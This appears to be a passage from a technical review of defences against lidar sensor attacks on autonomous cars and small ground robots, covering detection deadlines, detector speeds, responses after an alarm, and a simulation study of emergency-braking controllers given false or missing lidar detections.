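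When the researchers added a constant error in simulations of a turning vehicle, the adaptive detector met the deadline in all 100 runs, while the fixed window missed it in 34. But the adaptive detector exceeded the researchers' limit for false alarms in 71 runs, compared with five for the fixed window. When the attack delayed the sensor data, even the adaptive detector missed the deadline in 76 runs.

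A lidar-steered robot usually also locates the walls by lidar, so if an attacker makes a wall appear a metre farther away, the calculated deadline will be too late. Zhang and colleagues start the calculation from a state that has already left the detection window, which helps only if the detector would have flagged the attack by then. It is safer to calculate the deadline from camera distances, or to assume the corridor is as narrow as the narrowest in the building. The unsafe region should also include every position from which the robot can no longer stop in time.

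Calculating reachable states can be slow. Akowuah, Fletcher and Kong (2023), in *Variable Window and Deadline-Aware Sensor Attack Detector for Automotive CPS*, cite a method that took 39 minutes in one experiment. They instead forecast sensor readings from recent ones and set the deadline at the first moment the forecast becomes unsafe. This takes little computation, but the forecast describes the likely course of the drive, and an attacker who suddenly turns the wheels could make the vehicle hit a wall before the deadline.

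### How fast the published checks are

The table combines running times, which say how long the software needs, with detection delays, which also include the wait for enough evidence.

| Check | Time | Hardware or test vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 8.5 ms per car to compute | – |
| Shadow-Catcher | 3–21 ms per object to compute | Desktop processor |
| 3D-TC2 | 24 ms per scan to compute | Figures combined from several papers |
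| Watermark with a secret key | 32 ms per scan to compute | Laptop processor |
| Deep-RBF network | 44 ms to steer and check | Desktop computer |
| ADoPT | 0.7–2.1 s per scan to compute | Desktop graphics card |
| Search for objects that hide a car | 2.5–5.1 s per scan to compute | Intel i9-10920X and Nvidia RTX 6000 |
| SAVIOR | 0.1 s to detect | Small car following a line by camera |
| RIDS | 0.23–0.55 s to detect lidar attacks | Khepera III robot |
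| Variational autoencoder | about 0.9 s to detect heavy rain | Simulated car |
| Adaptive CUSUM (Akowuah and Kong) | 0.30–4.63 s to detect | Recorded data from a passenger car |
| Adaptive window (Zhang and colleagues) | about 0.05 s to detect | Radio-controlled car |

The first five can finish within the 100 ms between scans, although Shadow-Catcher might need slightly more for five objects. Most of the running times come from laptops or desktop computers, and a small UGV's computer may be several times slower. The motion checks need little computing power, but they can take seconds to detect a gradual change.

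The search for objects that hide a car can help even though it is slow. Zhang and colleagues built it for cars and acknowledge that it doesn't run in real time. In a simulation, a car travelling at 20 mph (32 km/h) approached a hidden vehicle 60 m ahead. Without the defence, its detector found the vehicle at 11 m and the car crashed. With the defence, the car slowed down during the search, confirmed the attack at about 25 m and changed lanes. A robot in a corridor rarely has 60 m in which to complete the search.

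### What to do after an alarm

Stopping is the simplest response, and the corridor robot needs only 25 cm to stop from 1 m/s. But stopping can be dangerous on a slope, on a level crossing or in front of following traffic. It also gives an attacker an easy way to immobilize the robot, because any disturbance that trips the check will do, whereas steering the robot into a wall takes a well-designed perturbation. The attacker can repeat this until the operator loses patience and switches the check off.

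When several vehicles depend on one another, one false stop can block the others. *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (Ghafouri and Koutsoukos, 2016) shows that false sensor data can cause either collisions or deadlock at an automated junction. The paper presents a controller that avoids both, so a design can treat deadlock as a failure, just as it does a collision.

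A false alarm does less harm if the robot only slows down. In the corridor example, halving the speed from 2 to 1 m/s increases the time available from a tenth of a second to nearly a second. The robot still steers by data that may be false, so slowing down mainly gives time for a second check. At 0.2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, it can stop within 3 cm, and a bumper switch or an ultrasonic sensor can then protect it without the lidar. Ordinary objects can also trigger a slowdown. A roadside billboard, for example, can be enough to start the search for hidden cars.

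The robot can also stop using the lidar and steer by its cameras. On Fang and Choromanska's truck, this would raise the typical steering error by about half. An attacker who finds the cameras easier to deceive could also trip the lidar check to force this switch. A backup also has to use different data from the system it replaces. The Connected Dependability Cage by Aslam and colleagues can switch from its neural networks to simple geometric rules when a scene looks unfamiliar. This would help if the networks misjudged the scene, but it would do little about false distances because the rules also use lidar data. For problems the vehicle can't resolve, the design calls in a remote operator, who is more useful once the vehicle has stopped.

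A milder approach is to give a doubtful command less influence. *Efficient and Robust LiDAR-Based End-to-End Navigation* (Liu, Amini and colleagues, 2021) describes a lidar steering network for a full-size vehicle that estimates its own uncertainty and uses it to combine several control predictions. With this method, a person had to take over less often during events such as sensor failures. Like other networks that learn to discount bad data, it may fail to detect a 2 cm perturbation.

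Holding the last trusted command works only for a fraction of a second. If the alarm comes mid-bend with the wheels turned 15 degrees, the corridor robot turns another 31 degrees for each second it holds that command at 1 m/s. The most recent command may also be based on manipulated scans. If the alarm needed three flagged scans, the software has to go back at least to the command before the first of them.

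The robot can continue for longer by dead reckoning from its wheel encoders and gyroscope, as ISD-SLAM does. However, it needs a path to follow, which a steering network doesn't provide, and it can't detect a person who steps in front of it. Its starting position may also be wrong. If an attack went unnoticed for ten seconds, the software needs a position from before the attack. An abstract listed by CPS-VO, a website for research on cyber-physical systems, describes a method that stores trustworthy data and discards compromised data. After an alarm, a neural network predicts the vehicle's state from the stored data. The researchers evaluated the method on recorded data and a ground vehicle simulator. A related project, CPS-VO's *Sensor Attack Detection and Recovery in Cyber-Physical Systems*, adds a deadline for returning the vehicle to a safe state.

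### When no alarm comes

Many vehicles have a last safeguard that brakes before a collision, whatever the planner or steering network commands. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, December 2025) examines how such safeguards behave when they receive false lidar detections.

The researchers simulated a car with two controllers. One brakes hard when the estimated time to collision falls below 1.2 seconds, and the other keeps a gap of at least 1.8 seconds to the car ahead. Both use objects from a lidar detector and a simple tracker. The researchers imitated the effects of known attacks by changing the detector's output, without altering any lidar points. The results therefore show what happens after an attack succeeds but don't measure how easily one would succeed.

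The car drove 120 undisturbed runs in each of six kinds of scenario, including motorway traffic, sudden cut-ins and parked vehicles. The most dangerous error was a missing object. When the car ahead disappeared from the detections for more than 0.4 seconds in motorway traffic, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the reappearing car as a new object and braked an average of 0.6 seconds late, during which a car at 90 km/h travels 15 m.

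False objects triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs, and in nearly three-quarters of those cases the object lasted less than 0.3 seconds. When detections alternated between scans, the car repeatedly braked and accelerated in 52.4% of runs. Flickering detections had disrupted the Passat's planner in a similar way. The car also braked half a second late when it overestimated distances by 20%, though an error of that size is far larger than a small perturbation.

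The researchers then changed only the controllers. Requiring an object to persist for three scans before it triggered emergency braking reduced false braking by 63.7%. Slowing down when detections became unstable cut collisions with the disappearing car from 27.3% to 9.4% and lengthened journeys by 6.8%. Together, all the changes reduced collisions across all scenarios by 68.9%.

The persistence rule probably did well because most of the false objects were brief, but an attacker who knows the rule can keep a false object in place for half a second. The rule may also delay braking for a real obstacle by two scans, and the researchers don't report that delay separately. Their baseline figures also seem inconsistent, because the car made emergency stops in 6.1% of the undisturbed runs even though the lowest time to collision was 1.6 seconds and the threshold for stopping was 1.2 seconds. The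 exact percentages may therefore be unreliable, but the explanation for the late braking is plausible, since a controller that loses track of an object has to restart its estimate.

The study covers braking on roads, and none of its controllers steers. Its clearest lesson for a UGV is that the emergency stop should not rely on the same lidar as the steering network. If it does, one false scan can turn the robot towards a wall and hide the wall from the emergency stop. A bumper switch or an ultrasonic sensor wired directly to the motor controller would still work even if every lidar check missed the attack. However, a bumper reacts only on contact, so the robot would have to drive slowly enough for the impact to be harmless.
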